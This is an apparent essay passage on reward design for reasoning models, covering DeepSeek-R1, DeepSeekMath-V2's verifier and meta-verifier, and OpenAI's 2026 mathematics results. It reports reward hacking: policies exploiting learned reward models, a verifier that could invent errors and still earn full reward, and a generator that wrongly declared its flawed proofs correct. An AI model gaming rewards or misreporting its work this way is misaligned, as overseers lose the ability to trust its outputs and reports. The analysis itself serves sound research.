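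DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. The report adds three objections to process reward models (PRMs):

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
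- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so developers have to keep retraining it.

"Inevitably" is a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. One graph shows a learned reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. That reward came from a helpfulness model that DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that didn't involve reasoning. The graph shows that optimizing for a preference score can damage programming ability, but it doesn't test a learned judge of correctness. The report gives no figures for the PRM experiments, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that PRMs can't work. In controlled experiments, a PRM's effect has depended heavily on the policy and on how the trainer used the scores.

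DeepSeek also accepted some learned judges. Its report describes using a language model to compare an answer with a known correct one as a robust way to limit reward hacking, at least when the answer is short and well defined. For general requests such as writing, DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeek-R1 model on learned preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training risked reward hacking.

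In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (September 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues repeat the case against learned rewards and list reward hacking among the method's open problems. They also report that exact checks can be slow in practice. Software-engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them. DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model. On AIME, where a program can check an answer almost instantly, the scores were 79.8% and 39.2%.

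In one of the few direct comparisons in *DeepSeek-R1*, a much denser training signal worked better. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, mostly with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
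|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's answers | 72.6% | 57.2% |

Imitation gives the model a target at every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one score per answer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denser feedback, because the examples also contained the skills of a far larger model. That model had learned much of its reasoning from outcome rewards, so imitation doesn't remove the need for them. DeepSeek concludes that copying a stronger model is cheap and works well, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require better base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

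### A learned verifier for written proofs

Ten months after the first DeepSeek-R1 report, DeepSeek trained a model with the kind of reward it had avoided for R1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that checking final answers has two limits. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a proof problem often has no final number to check. They wanted proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check directly.

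They began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of a model's proofs. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then trained a language model to act as a verifier, which lists the problems in a proof before giving a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

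$$1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its output has the right format.

Under this reward, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the errors it reported, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports on proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate.

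The rise to 0.96 is limited evidence of improvement because the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to exploit the meta-verifier would also have raised that number.

The model that writes the proofs, the generator, also has to assess its own work. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. With a correctly formatted answer, its reward is

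$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. The table shows the rewards when $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

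A failed proof receives some reward if the generator reports the failure. This also gives GRPO a signal in some groups where every proof is wrong, though in those groups the generator learns to judge proofs rather than to write them. A correct proof still receives far more reward than an accurate report of a bad one.

As the generator improved, it produced proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by having the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every report of a problem. A proof got a low label if enough confirmed reports supported that label, and a label of 1 if no confirmed problem turned up. In unclear cases, they discarded the proof or sent it to experts. In the last two rounds, the automatic process replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers say its labels agreed well with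 expert judgments, but give no figure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't rest on the verifier's opinion. (A comparison in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems does, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.)

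These scores also depended on a lot of computation after training. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Repeated checking can make a mediocre verifier strict. If each check had only a 10% chance of detecting an error, and the checks were independent, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 times. But if the verifier tends to miss a certain kind of error, every check may miss it.

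*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a learned verifier can supply useful rewards for strict reasoning if developers keep retraining it. This only partly answers DeepSeek's earlier objection about reward hacking and retraining, because DeepSeek accepted the extra work of retraining and automated much of it. The result is consistent with the objections to PRMs, because the verifier scores whole proofs and never has to divide them into steps.

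The report doesn't isolate what the learned reward contributed. It includes no otherwise identical runs that keep the verifier fixed, remove the meta-verifier, or use Lean as the judge. The published scores come from the best proofs the search found, so they don't show how often the verifier rewarded wrong proofs during training.

### Research mathematics and undisclosed rewards

By autumn 2026, language models were solving open problems in research mathematics, where a single false step can invalidate a proof. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that by September 21, a model that began training on August 28 had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

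On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems and shared Lean versions of some proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

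So language models can solve some tasks with logical constraints, including tasks harder than any in the experiments on rewards. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, describes earlier results of this kind as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. An existence proof doesn't show how often a method works. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

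Developers don't always report how many problems their models attempted. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in the summer of 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000 at its usual token prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution.

Even a complete list of successes and failures wouldn't reveal which reward produced the ability. What developers have said about training is general:

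- OpenAI attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model".
- The model that settled the unit distance problem in May was a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.
- For the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's team used reinforcement learning methods that could improve reasoning in many fields, as Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes.
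- Google trained its 2025 Olympiad model with reinforcement learning on more multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, in a statement that *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* quotes. It also gave the model extra thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints.

None of these descriptions identifies the reward. They are compatible with plain outcome checks, a learned verifier like DeepSeek's, step-by-step feedback from Lean, or a mixture, so the results are not evidence for any one of them.

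The Lean files don't settle the matter either, because Lean checks that a finished proof establishes its formal statement, whatever reward the model trained on. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's staff helped put the summer's proofs into Lean, while the model produced the mathematical arguments. A checker is also useful after training, regardless of the reward, because it can pick out the correct proofs from a model that usually fails.

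DeepSeek disclosed its reward, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results on AIME are better evidence of which rewards work than the 722 manuscripts are, even though the AIME problems are far easier.
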